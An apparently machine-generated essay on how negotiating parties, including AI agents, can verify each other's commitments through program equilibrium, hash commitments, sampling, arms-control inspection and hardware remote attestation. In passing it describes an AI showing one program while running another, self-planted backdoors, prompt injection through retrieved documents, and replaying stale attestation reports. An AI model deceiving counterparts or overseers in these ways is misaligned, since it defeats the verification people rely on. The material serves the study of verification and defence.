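# Verifiable commitments between negotiating parties who cannot inspect each other's hardware

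## What must a party check before it believes a commitment?

A commitment is a promise or threat in which one party tells another what it will do, usually on some condition. Game theorists call a commitment credible when the other party has good reason to believe that the first will carry it out. A verifiable commitment comes with evidence that the party making it (the prover) supplies and the party deciding whether to believe it (the verifier) can test. States that limit their weapons and firms that sign contracts have long used inspectors, auditors and courts for this purpose.

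When the parties act through computers, each can show the other the program that will make its decisions, which is more than a government or a board of directors can usually offer. But neither can freely inspect the other's machines to check that they are running that program. The reasons for wanting evidence that they are come from game theory, while the methods for producing it come mostly from cryptography, hardware security and arms control.

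### Why a bare promise changes nothing

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates with caps. Bill's cap is blue but he likes red better, and Rose's is red but she likes blue better. For both of them, having two caps beats having one, and even the less-liked colour beats going without. Each must decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). In the table, two caps are worth 5, the preferred cap 3, one's own cap 1 and no cap 0, with Bill's payoff listed first.

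| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Bill defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 3 by handing over his and 5 by keeping it. If she keeps hers, he gets 0 by handing his over and 1 by keeping it. Keeping is better for him either way. Rose faces the same payoffs, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had handed them over.

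Suppose Rose promises to hand over her cap, and Bill believes she will do it with probability p. Cooperating then earns him 3p on average, and defecting earns him 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p, which is positive for every p and grows with p, so defection is more attractive to Bill if he fully believes the promise than if he ignores it. He has little reason to believe it anyway, because Rose gives up nothing by making it and would use the same words whatever she meant to do.

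Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a person can make someone else believe a claim about his own future conduct by making the claim true. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party that loses him $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He has to show the seller the bet, because a bet the seller doesn't know about would restrict the buyer without helping him bargain.

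Promises are the most relevant part of Schelling's essay here. A party needs a promise whenever an agreement leaves an incentive to cheat, and binding promises are often hard to make. Schelling's example is the corporation's "right" to be sued, without which nobody would have grounds to lend it money. Slantchev (2014) sorts the ways of gaining credibility into reducing one's freedom of action, manipulating future payoffs and manipulating risk. A penalty changes payoffs, so if Rose had to forfeit more than 2 for keeping her cap, handing it over would become her better choice whatever Bill did.

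That would be a bad commitment for Rose to make. Once Bill sees that she must hand over her cap, he keeps his own and takes 5. She needs a commitment to cooperate on condition that Bill does. Schelling analysed a game with the same structure. If the players can move in turn, only one needs to make an enforceable promise not to cheat, because the other can then safely go first. If they must move at the same time, both need enforceable promises. He also described a solution for goods that, unlike a single cap, can be divided. Two donors who distrust each other can each pay a large gift in small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment.

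### Programs that read each other

Two players who move at the same moment can each make their move depend on the other's if they hand in computer programs instead of moves, as Tennenholtz (2004) proposed in *Program Equilibrium*. He built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. One shared computer runs both players' programs, and each program can read the other's text before it picks a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by handing in a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

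For the prisoner's dilemma, a very short program is enough. It compares its own text with that of the other player's program, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Later writers call it CliqueBot.

Suppose Bill and Rose both hand it in. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Rose hands in anything else, the texts no longer match and Bill's program defects. This happens whether she submits a program that always defects, a near-copy with a different last line, or the same program with one extra space. She then gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates, instead of 3. Bill would lose in the same way by deviating, so neither has a reason to. This works because Rose cannot change what her program does without changing its text, which Bill's program checks.

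Reading each other's programs makes a deal possible but doesn't determine which deal the players reach. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that defect against everyone are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players can reach with their available moves, including by choosing at random, provided that each player gets at least what he could secure if the other tried to minimize his payoff. In the cap game, that minimum is 1.

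Requiring an exact copy causes trouble in practice, since two honest parties who write their programs separately will not produce the same text. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all possible proofs up to a set length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate once the length limit is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses simulation instead. With a small probability ε his program simply cooperates, and otherwise it simulates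 the other program and cooperates if the simulated program does. The occasional unconditional cooperation stops the two programs from simulating each other forever, and it gives a defector little to gain. A player who always defects against this program averages 1 + 4ε, which is 1.2 when ε is 0.05, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a general form of the program cannot run more than one simulation without the risk of an endless regress, so it is poorly suited to games with more than two players. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) replaced proofs with language models that read the other side's code and estimate what it will do.

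### The published program and the acting program

Tennenholtz's argument relies on Bill and Rose sharing a computer. The same machine compares the files and runs them, so the file that Bill's program reads must be the file that acts for Rose. If Bill and Rose each have their own computer, nothing guarantees this. The published program, which Rose shows to Bill, may differ from the acting program, which controls her resources. Every result in the last few paragraphs assumes that they are the same.

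Researchers are mostly open about the assumption. Critch and colleagues state that their results hold where each side has full visibility into the other's "true operating procedures". DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe the earlier work as about "mutually transparent" agents, and *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* likewise treats transparent source code as the starting point of that work. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) drops several older assumptions, including that the agents can verify each other's source code, but it keeps the assumption that any commitments they make are fully credible, which leaves open where the credibility comes from.

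Nisan Stiennon described the difficulty in comments on a draft of *Proof of Collusion*, an online essay about cooperation between AI systems. An AI could write DUPOC, present it to a counterpart as its own source code, and defect after the counterpart cooperates. In the cap game, the AI would get 5 and the counterpart would get 0.

This does not contradict the proof by Critch and colleagues that no opponent can ever exploit DUPOC. Suppose the victim was running a genuine DUPOC. It received a text, searched for a proof that a program with this text would cooperate, and found a valid one, but the proof was about a program that had no part in the game. In Stiennon's terms, an agent A1 can prove any number of things about a program A2 that it possesses, but cooperation also requires a proof that A1 and A2 are the same. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, makes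 the same point about proofs that keep the code secret. A verifier can learn that some piece of code is safe and still have no assurance that the agent it is dealing with runs that code.

A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows how much the gap matters. They say a player has undetectable deviations if she could replace any program she might submit with another that looks the same to her opponent and makes any move she likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only remaining pure equilibrium outcomes (those without random choice between programs) are the pure equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

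Suppose Bill and Rose were in an equilibrium where both cooperate. If Rose swaps in a lookalike program that defects, Bill's program receives the same information as before and still cooperates, so Rose gets 5 instead of 3. Because she gains by switching, mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails even if only Rose can make such a swap. She will defect in any equilibrium, and Bill will defect too, since defecting guarantees him at least 1 and cooperating would get him 0.

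If a party can show one program and run another, it can deviate in any way without being detected, because the published code doesn't limit what it does. That code is then no more credible than the bare promise Rose began with. Testing the program from outside gives only limited assurance. Duclaux and colleagues observe that if Bill sees only how Rose's program responds to a set of test inputs, she can deviate on every other input. Tests constrain her only if her program cannot distinguish them from real inputs.

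In 2022, game theory seems to have had little work on how an agent could gain enough evidence that it had received another agent's actual code. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, considered whether very capable AI systems would avoid costly conflict with each other. One ground for optimism was that such systems could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies. A reader asked how anyone would know that the copy was a true one. The authors' side replied that they knew of no paper in open-source game theory, the study of programs that read each other, that really discussed this question. They had assumed that advanced systems might solve the practical problem in ways people cannot foresee, but they added that such systems might equally find unforeseen ways to deceive each other.

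### Four things to check

Before Bill relies on Rose's program, he needs to know that the code does what she says, that her hardware runs that code, that the code controls her resources, and that it will still control them when the promise falls due. Any one of these can be false even if the other three are true.

Of the four questions, Bill can settle only whether the code is as described using his own computer. He has the text, and he can read it, simulate it or try to prove things about it. No general method will tell him what an arbitrary program does. This is Rice's theorem, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites as a practical obstacle to program equilibrium. But Bill can refuse any program that he cannot analyse, as DUPOC in effect does, and leave Rose to write one that he can. This is easy for five lines of code and very hard for a large neural network.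 *Proof of Collusion*, which its author offers as a loose collection of ideas, also raises the worry that an AI might plant a backdoor in its own code that no feasible amount of computing would expose.

Bill must check that Rose's hardware runs the code, since this is where Stiennon's AI cheats. He cannot learn this by studying the code, because it is a fact about a machine in Rose's possession. He needs evidence from the machine, for instance through remote attestation, in which a key held in the hardware signs a report of the software the machine has loaded.

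A party must check whether the other side's program controls the assets it commits. Suppose that Rose's computer runs the published program and the program selects "cooperate", but the red cap is in a drawer and Rose has the key, so she still decides what happens to it. In Tennenholtz's model, the shared computer works out which moves the programs select, but it need not have the authority to carry them out. He made the standard assumption that the selected moves take place, but real parties cannot assume this. Rose might run the published program on one machine for show and hold her assets on another, or give her program the password to an account that she can also empty herself. The same problem arises when a party negotiates through an agent whom it can later disown.

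The remaining problem is that a commitment can change after it has been checked. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists, among the difficulties for commitments made through programs, that a party may modify its code after the other has inspected it. A commitment can also lapse without any change to code. In Schelling's house sale, the buyer has made a real bet with a third party and honestly shown it to the seller. The seller can still offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell the house for $16,000, in which case the third party wins nothing. If Bill checks a commitment on Monday and wants to rely on it on Friday, he needs some reason to think that nobody could have changed the arrangement in between, or that he would have noticed. One proposal is for the two parties to build the machine together and watch it from then on.

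### Hashes, signatures and hash commitments

Nearly every technical method for these checks uses two tools from cryptography, and neither requires any access to the other side's machines.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash. A hash can therefore identify a file. If Bill spends a month studying a program of a million lines and records its hash, he can later check whether another file is the same program by comparing their hashes. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes using such a hash as the identity of an AI agent, so that an agent with modified code would no longer pass as the original.

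A hash commitment uses the fingerprint to fix a choice without revealing it yet. Suppose Bill and Rose trade by letter, and each is afraid of naming a move first. Rose writes the word "cooperate" followed by a long random number, computes the hash of the whole line, and posts only the hash to Bill on Monday. On Wednesday Bill announces his move. On Friday Rose sends him the line itself, and he computes its hash and compares it with the one from Monday. If they match, she chose her move before she knew his, because she has no practical way to find a line with "defect" that has the same hash. The random number protects Rose, since without it Bill could have hashed both possible words on Monday and seen which one matched. Similarly, publishing the hash of secret code is safe enough as long as nobody can guess the code, which is a small qualification to the claim in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*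 that such a hash leaks nothing about the code and so can be public.

Rose can use a whole program instead of the word. Bill then knows that she fixed the program's text by Monday, but not that she runs it. She can also refuse to send the line on Friday, and even if she sends it, she still has the cap.

A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. Rose keeps a private key secret and lets anyone have the matching public key. She uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the private key and that the file has not changed since. If Rose signs her published program, she cannot later deny having vouched for it. This helps Bill somewhat if he can sue her or if her other trading partners would hear of the dispute, because he can show exactly what she claimed, but he would still have to show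 that she ran something else.

Stiennon's AI could have validly signed its copy of DUPOC, but the signature would have shown only who supplied the text. For a signature to be evidence of what a machine is running, the key must be held in a component that signs only true reports, and the machine's owner must be unable to extract the key.

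## How much evidence is enough to act on?

Bill can never be completely sure that Rose runs the program she showed him, but he can still sensibly hand over his cap if he is confident enough. How confident he must be depends on what he gains if she is honest and what he loses if she is not.

Suppose that with probability p Rose runs a conditional cooperator, a program that hands over her cap if Bill's program will hand over his and otherwise keeps it. With probability 1 − p she runs a program that always defects. Write R for Bill's payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S when he cooperates and she defects. Cooperating earns him pR + (1 − p)S on average. Defecting earns him P, because both of the programs Rose might be running defect against him. So cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

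p ≥ (P − S)/(R − S).

In the cap game R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, so p must be at least 1/3. Bill stands to gain 2 points if Rose complies and lose 1 if she cheats, so he should cooperate even if he thinks she is somewhat more likely to be cheating than not.

Misplaced trust often does more harm than a cap. A state that scraps its missiles while its rival hides some may lose a war. If S is −10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to 11/13, or about 0.85, since Bill now risks 11 points to gain 2.

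The formula leaves out the 5 points Bill would get for keeping his cap while Rose gives up hers, because he can never earn them against a conditional cooperator. That is true only if Rose's program correctly predicts what Bill will do. Suppose it misses his defection half the time. Even if Bill is certain that she runs it, defecting earns him 5 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 3, which is no worse than cooperating. Bill's reason to cooperate therefore depends on how well Rose can check him.

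### What passing a test shows

Suppose Bill's threshold for cooperating is a 0.85 probability that Rose is honest, and he starts out thinking she is equally likely to be honest or a cheat. He can give her a test that 95% of honest parties and 20% of cheats pass. If 100 honest parties and 100 cheats took it, 115 would pass, and 95 of those would be honest. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the probability that Rose is honest if she passes is 95/115, or about 0.83, which is just below the threshold. If only 10% of cheats could pass, it would be 95/105, or about 0.90, and Bill should cooperate.

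The calculation is easier to reuse when written as odds. A threshold of 11/13 means odds of 11 to 2 that Rose is honest. A pass multiplies Bill's starting odds by the ratio of the honest pass rate to the cheats' pass rate. If he starts from even odds, he needs that ratio to be at least 5.5, so cheats must pass no more than about 17% of the time. Raising the honest pass rate hardly helps him. Even if all honest parties passed, a test that 20% of cheats also pass would give a ratio of only 5. If Bill started by giving Rose a one in five chance of being honest, he would need a ratio of 22, and so a test that fewer than 1 in 20 cheats could pass.

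He might instead run the weaker test twice. Each pass multiplies the odds by 4.75, so two passes would take him from 0.5 to about 0.96, provided that a cheat who passes once is still as likely to fail the second time. But if Rose gets through by showing Bill a lookalike machine, the same machine will get her through again, and he learns almost nothing from the second pass. Bill also needs to use the pass rate for cheats who have studied the test and prepared for it. A rate measured on careless cheats would make him overconfident.

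### Checking a sample

Many commitments cover a long series of events. Suppose Rose promises that none of the million transactions her computers handle this month will break a certain rule, and Bill can examine only some of them. He picks n at random and finds no violations.

If a share f of transactions break the rule, the chance that n random picks all miss them is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean checks, Bill can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the transactions break the rule, and after 10,000, that fewer than 0.03% do. The total number of transactions hardly matters, so the method works as well for a billion as for a million. It requires that Rose cannot predict which transactions Bill will pick, that the list he picks from omits no violations, and that he recognises a violation when he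 sees one.

Random checks protect well against harm that builds up a little with each violation, but they give almost no protection against a single decisive act. Suppose Rose needs to break the rule only once, to empty an account or copy a secret. If Bill checks 300 of a million transactions, he has a 0.03% chance of catching her. For a 95% chance, he would have to check 950,000. The threat of later punishment wouldn't deter her much either, because with so small a chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be more than 3,000 times her gain.

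Bill can do better by changing the agreement. Dividing it into instalments, as Schelling suggests, limits what any one act can achieve, so a decisive result would take a series of acts, which Bill can sample. Alternatively, the parties can arrange that anything decisive has to pass through a channel used so little that Bill can check everything in it.

### Can slight noise make a commitment worthless?

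So far, better evidence has made Bill more willing to cooperate, and slightly imperfect evidence has been almost as good as perfect evidence. But in *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) studied games in which a leader commits to an action and a follower observes it before responding. He found that if the follower's observation is even slightly noisy, the leader loses the whole benefit of committing.

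The same reasoning applies to the cap game. Suppose that in equilibrium Rose always runs the conditional cooperator, and Bill understands the game, so he knows this. If she fails the test, Bill is already certain that she is honest, so he concludes that she is one of the 5% of honest parties who fail and hands over his cap anyway. But if he hands it over whatever the result, Rose would do better to cheat, which gets her 5 instead of 3, so this is not an equilibrium. Making the test more accurate does not help as long as an honest party could fail it, because by Bayes' rule such a failure cannot change Bill's mind if he starts out certain that Rose is honest. The argument does not apply to a perfect test, because an honest Rose could never fail it and a failure would force Bill to change his mind.

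Bagwell's result requires noise that could produce any signal after any action, and a follower with a single best response to each action. It also covers only pure strategies, in which neither player randomises. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) argues that the result depends on this last restriction. It shows that Bagwell's game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players randomise. When the noise is small, the outcome of that equilibrium is close to what the leader would get under perfect observation.

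The cap game also has such an equilibrium. With the original payoffs and the test that 95% of honest parties and 10% of cheats pass, Rose runs the conditional cooperator 90% of the time and cheats otherwise. Bill always cooperates when she passes, and he cooperates three times in seven when she fails. A failure now lowers his belief that she is honest from 0.9 to exactly 1/3, which leaves him indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Rose is also indifferent, since she averages about 2.94 whether she is honest or cheats. That is slightly below the 3 she would get with a perfect test and far above the 1 she gets when both defect. If the test were wrong only 1% of the time in each direction, she would be honest about 98% of the time and average 2.99.

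A noisy test can thus support cooperation as long as Bill keeps some doubt about what Rose will do. The reply is weakened by the existence of several equilibria, including mutual defection. Van Damme and Hurkens argued for their equilibrium using a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria, which a reader need not accept. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reassuring result to games with many leaders and followers. It showed that at least one outcome that rational players could reach under perfect observation has a close counterpart under small noise, except in games whose payoffs happen to coincide in special ways.

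Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this question on students in Berlin. A leader could commit to a move that earned 4.80 marks if the follower gave way, compared with 3.20 if neither player gained an advantage. The follower received a signal of the leader's move, and a random draw decided whether the signal was right. When it was wrong 1% of the time, 13 of 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. When it was wrong 10% of the time, 7 of 20 committed in the first round and 14 of 20 in the fifth, and in a separate session of ten rounds the number rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Followers mostly trusted the signal. Of 212 who received a signal that the leader had committed, 16 refused to give way.

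So commitment still worked despite noise among people who had some practice, but the errors in these games were drawn at random from an urn. Rose would try to produce errors in her own favour, and we can learn little from the experiment about how followers would respond to a leader who does that.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, trace the problem to the follower's certainty. Bagwell's follower learns nothing from looking because she already knows what the leader has done. They think this rarely happens outside a model, because one party can almost always doubt another's rationality, preferences or beliefs. Their main example also suggests what kind of check to ask for. The follower sees the leader's move perfectly with some probability and otherwise sees nothing, and she knows which has happened. If the chance of seeing is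 at least 3/4, the leader commits in a pure-strategy equilibrium, and the follower gives way even when she has seen nothing. In pure strategies, then, a conclusive check that happens three times in four can support a commitment that a signal that always arrives with 99% accuracy cannot.

Costly observation raises a similar difficulty. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader, the equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the follower could not observe at all. If Bill is sure that Rose is honest, he will not pay to check, and then she has no reason to be honest. Here too, the value of commitment returns when the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that the full value can also return when players randomise,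 in contests where the second mover decides how precise an observation to buy.

In some games the follower would prefer not to see the leader's move. Huck and Müller's followers earned 2.40 marks by giving way to a committed leader, but would have earned 4.80 if the leader had known that they could not see his move. DiGiovanni expects that AI systems bargaining with each other might close their information channels for this reason, to show a counterpart that it would gain nothing by committing first to a high demand. If both sides do this, they may end up with incompatible demands. Bill has no such motive in the cap game, because Rose's commitment is a promise that benefits him.

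### What it costs to be checked

Rose may have honest reasons to refuse a test. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such reasons are the main obstacle to agreements between states to limit weapons. The usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, leaves open why states so often refuse to give inspectors enough access to remove that fear.

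In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly invest in weapons while another monitors it. The monitor's chance of detecting an investment must be high enough to deter cheating. This minimum rises if the state can arm quickly or if the new weapons would greatly shift the balance of power. There is also a maximum, because the access needed for detection lets the monitor learn other things, such as where the state's defences are weak. Past a certain point, the monitor would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

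In the model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With near-perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would learn of cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. It would therefore lose nothing by trying one, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The disputes were mostly about Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials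 discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that it had weapons to hide. By Bayes' rule, a refusal is evidence of cheating only to the extent that cheaters refuse more often than honest parties, and a ruler who feared a coup had reason to refuse whether or not he had weapons. The recordings are good evidence of Saddam's motives. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security, but that is harder to test.

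Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals could monitor construction through spies and newspapers. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy, as they did in the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept them itself. The eventual proposal gave inspectors access to one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. *Better Monitoring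 and Better Spying* (2021) warns that new technologies such as small satellites and AI can improve monitoring, but may make states less willing to accept an agreement if the technologies also improve espionage.

Rose is in a similar position if the machine that runs her published program also stores her passwords or the worst deal she would accept. Bill may need a test that no more than 17% of cheats can pass, and giving him the access it requires may expose secrets that are worth more to her than the deal.

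### Disclosure with conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton consider whether a party could reveal its secrets only to a counterpart that has committed not to exploit them. In their example, one country offers another a division of disputed territory and goes to war if the second country refuses. The first country does not know whether the second country's army is strong or weak, or which of two places in the second country is vulnerable to a surprise attack. Attacking the right place would benefit the first country, but the loss from attacking the wrong one would be larger, so it will not attack on a guess.

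A strong country would like to prove its strength to get a better offer, but it keeps inspectors out because they would also find its army's weak point. If the country making the offer thinks the army is probably weak, it offers terms that only a weak country would accept. If the army is in fact strong, the two countries fight a war that harms both, even though each could have revealed everything it knew.

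DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is a device that discloses a party's information only if the other party's device has a matching commitment to disclose and to carry out the agreed actions. Anyone who submits a different device learns nothing and faces punishment. In general, the punishment works only with this secrecy, since a cheat who knew the others' secrets might be able to avoid it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices the parties can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it would get under punishment, including those that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. In the example, the strong country could admit the inspectors because the first country's device would already rule out the surprise attack.

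They also give a version for ordinary programs. It extends Oesterheld's simulating program so that, with a small probability ε, the program both discloses and cooperates unconditionally. A cheat can gain at most the largest payoff in the game multiplied by (1/(1 − ε)² − 1), which is about 2% of that payoff when ε is 0.01.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that the gap between the published program and the one that acts remains. Another obstacle they raise is that a counterpart may be able to read private information from the code. They suggest keeping secrets in a separate module that the counterpart never sees. Alternatively, AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies inspect each other in full and report only what their commitments allow. If a copy tried to send out anything more, the box would delete its contents. This would require no decisions from a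 mediator, but both sides would have to trust the box.

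## What can be proved from a distance about a running program?

Suppose Bill has read and approved of Rose's published program but will never see her computer. He needs evidence about what her machine does, but she could make up any data she sends him. Two methods make such evidence hard to fake. In remote attestation, a chip in Rose's machine signs a report of the software the machine has loaded. In a cryptographic proof of computation, Rose supplies a mathematical argument that a certain program gives a certain output, and Bill checks it on his own computer.

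### A signed report, step by step

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the roles in remote attestation. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, but it is informational and not itself a standard. Rose's machine is the attester, which produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. Bill can be both verifier and relying party. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to report accurately. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that the evidence should match.

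At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private signing key into the chip, or the chip generates one itself, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. Bill can then tell a report signed by a genuine chip from one that Rose typed on an ordinary computer. He has to trust the manufacturer to certify only keys inside genuine chips and to keep no copies of those keys. He also has to trust that Rose can't extract the key from the chip, even though she can open the case and attack the chip with laboratory tools.

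When Rose switches the machine on, it measures, or hashes, each piece of software before running it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel could then hash an application. A false kernel can't fake its own hash, because the bootloader computes it before the kernel runs. Nothing measures the read-only code, which is called a root of trust, so Bill has to rely on the manufacturer's assurances about it.

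Many machines keep these measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend a register, which makes the chip replace the old value with a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement).

Suppose the bootloader's hash is b and the unaltered kernel's hash is k. The register starts at 0 and ends at H(H(0 ‖ b) ‖ k). If Rose loads an altered kernel, the register ends at a different value, and she would have to break the hash function to get back to the original one. She can clear the register by restarting the machine, but that also restarts the measuring.

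Bill next sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip signs it together with the register values. Without the nonce, Rose could run the published program on Monday, save the signed report, load something else, and send Monday's report whenever Bill asked. The nonce prevents this only if the verifier's software checks that the number in the report matches the one Bill sent.

The nonce comparison is easy to leave out. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) examined Veraison, an open-source reference implementation of the verifier. Its two modules for TPM reports checked the signature and the measurements but never compared the report's nonce with the verifier's. The verifier still copied its own nonce into the results it issued, which made them look fresh. Sokolov submitted an old report to one of the modules in a new session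 and got a favourable verdict. For the other module, he relied on reading the source code. The modules for three other kinds of hardware did compare the nonces.

Sokolov used a software TPM, but a real chip would not have helped, because the missing check was on the verifier's side. He reported the gap in June 2026, and the verifier rejected the old report once he had added the check. In July a Veraison maintainer approved a change that makes the nonce available for comparison but does not include the rule that compares it.

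Bill then follows the certificates from the signing key up to the manufacturer's public key, which he must have obtained in a way Rose could not tamper with. Finally, he compares the measurement with the reference value for the published build. If he can compile the published source code and get exactly the same file as Rose, he can work out this value himself. Otherwise he has to trust whoever supplies it. A match shows that the machine started the published software and nothing else in the layers it measured.

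A TPM report can cover everything from the firmware upwards, so Bill may have to judge a whole operating system. A trusted execution environment (TEE) gives him less to judge by isolating part of the software from the rest of the machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six TEE platforms. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of one application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Protecting the whole virtual machine makes existing software easier to protect but leaves Bill with more code to trust. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the memory of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs large neural networks. In a 2025 industry survey that the paper cites, 18% of organisations already had TEEs in production and another 57% were testing them.

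### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report identifies the software, but Bill still has to work out what that software will do. If the published program reads its final move from a settings file that the machine doesn't measure, Rose can change the move without changing the measurement. A neural network raises the same problem, because its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a report covers a particular model only if the machine measures the model file, and that not all operators arrange this.

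Even if the machine measures the weights, Rose may be able to steer the program through its input. Forough and colleagues describe attacks in which an instruction hidden in a retrieved document redirects an AI agent without changing its code or its measurement.

The software may also change after the machine has measured it. An attacker who takes over a running program through a bug does not change the start-up measurement. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine's state can always change immediately after it produces a report, and that the nonce shows when the chip signed the report, while the measurements may be much older. Rose can also restart the machine with other software. Bill can demand a new report just before the exchange, which shortens the time between the two but does not eliminate it.

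The report also doesn't show what other machines Rose has, one of which may control her assets. She could answer Bill from an ordinary computer, forward his nonce to a machine running the program he expects, and pass its genuine report back to him.

A key made inside the TEE helps with both tricks. The published program generates a new key pair, and the chip includes a hash of the public key in the report it signs. Intel's SGX reports have a field for such data. If the hardware is sound and the program never reveals the private key, Bill knows that only this program holds it. He can then encrypt his messages so that only the program can read them. If Rose's money sits in an account that can be controlled only with that key, the published program is also the one that acts on the account. Rose can still switch the machine off, but then nobody can move the money, including her. The arrangement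 doesn't help with a cap in a drawer, and Bill learns nothing from it about her other accounts.

Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending attestation to a whole data centre. Processors and network chips can already produce reports, but only piecemeal. Aarne would combine these and add tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. The standards that a mandate or an agreement would need do not exist yet. Such a data centre would let Bill account for all the machines in one building, but he would still have to find out whether Rose had another.

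Reports also carry some of the security risks of inspection. A report showing that Rose's firmware is outdated would help Bill attack her machine. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that Rose could first ask for a report on the verifier's machine, but then the verifier's side has to go first and needs evidence that it can safely show to a stranger. They also describe an arrangement modelled on passports, in which a separate verifier examines Rose's evidence and gives her a signed result to show to Bill. She can then keep the details from him, provided they both trust the verifier.

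### When the manufacturer answers to one side

Attestation requires Bill to trust the chip's manufacturer, so it "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", as Sokolov puts it. If Bill and Rose run two small firms that buy chips from the same large company, that trust may be reasonable. The company would gain little by helping one customer cheat another, and its business depends on customers believing its certificates.

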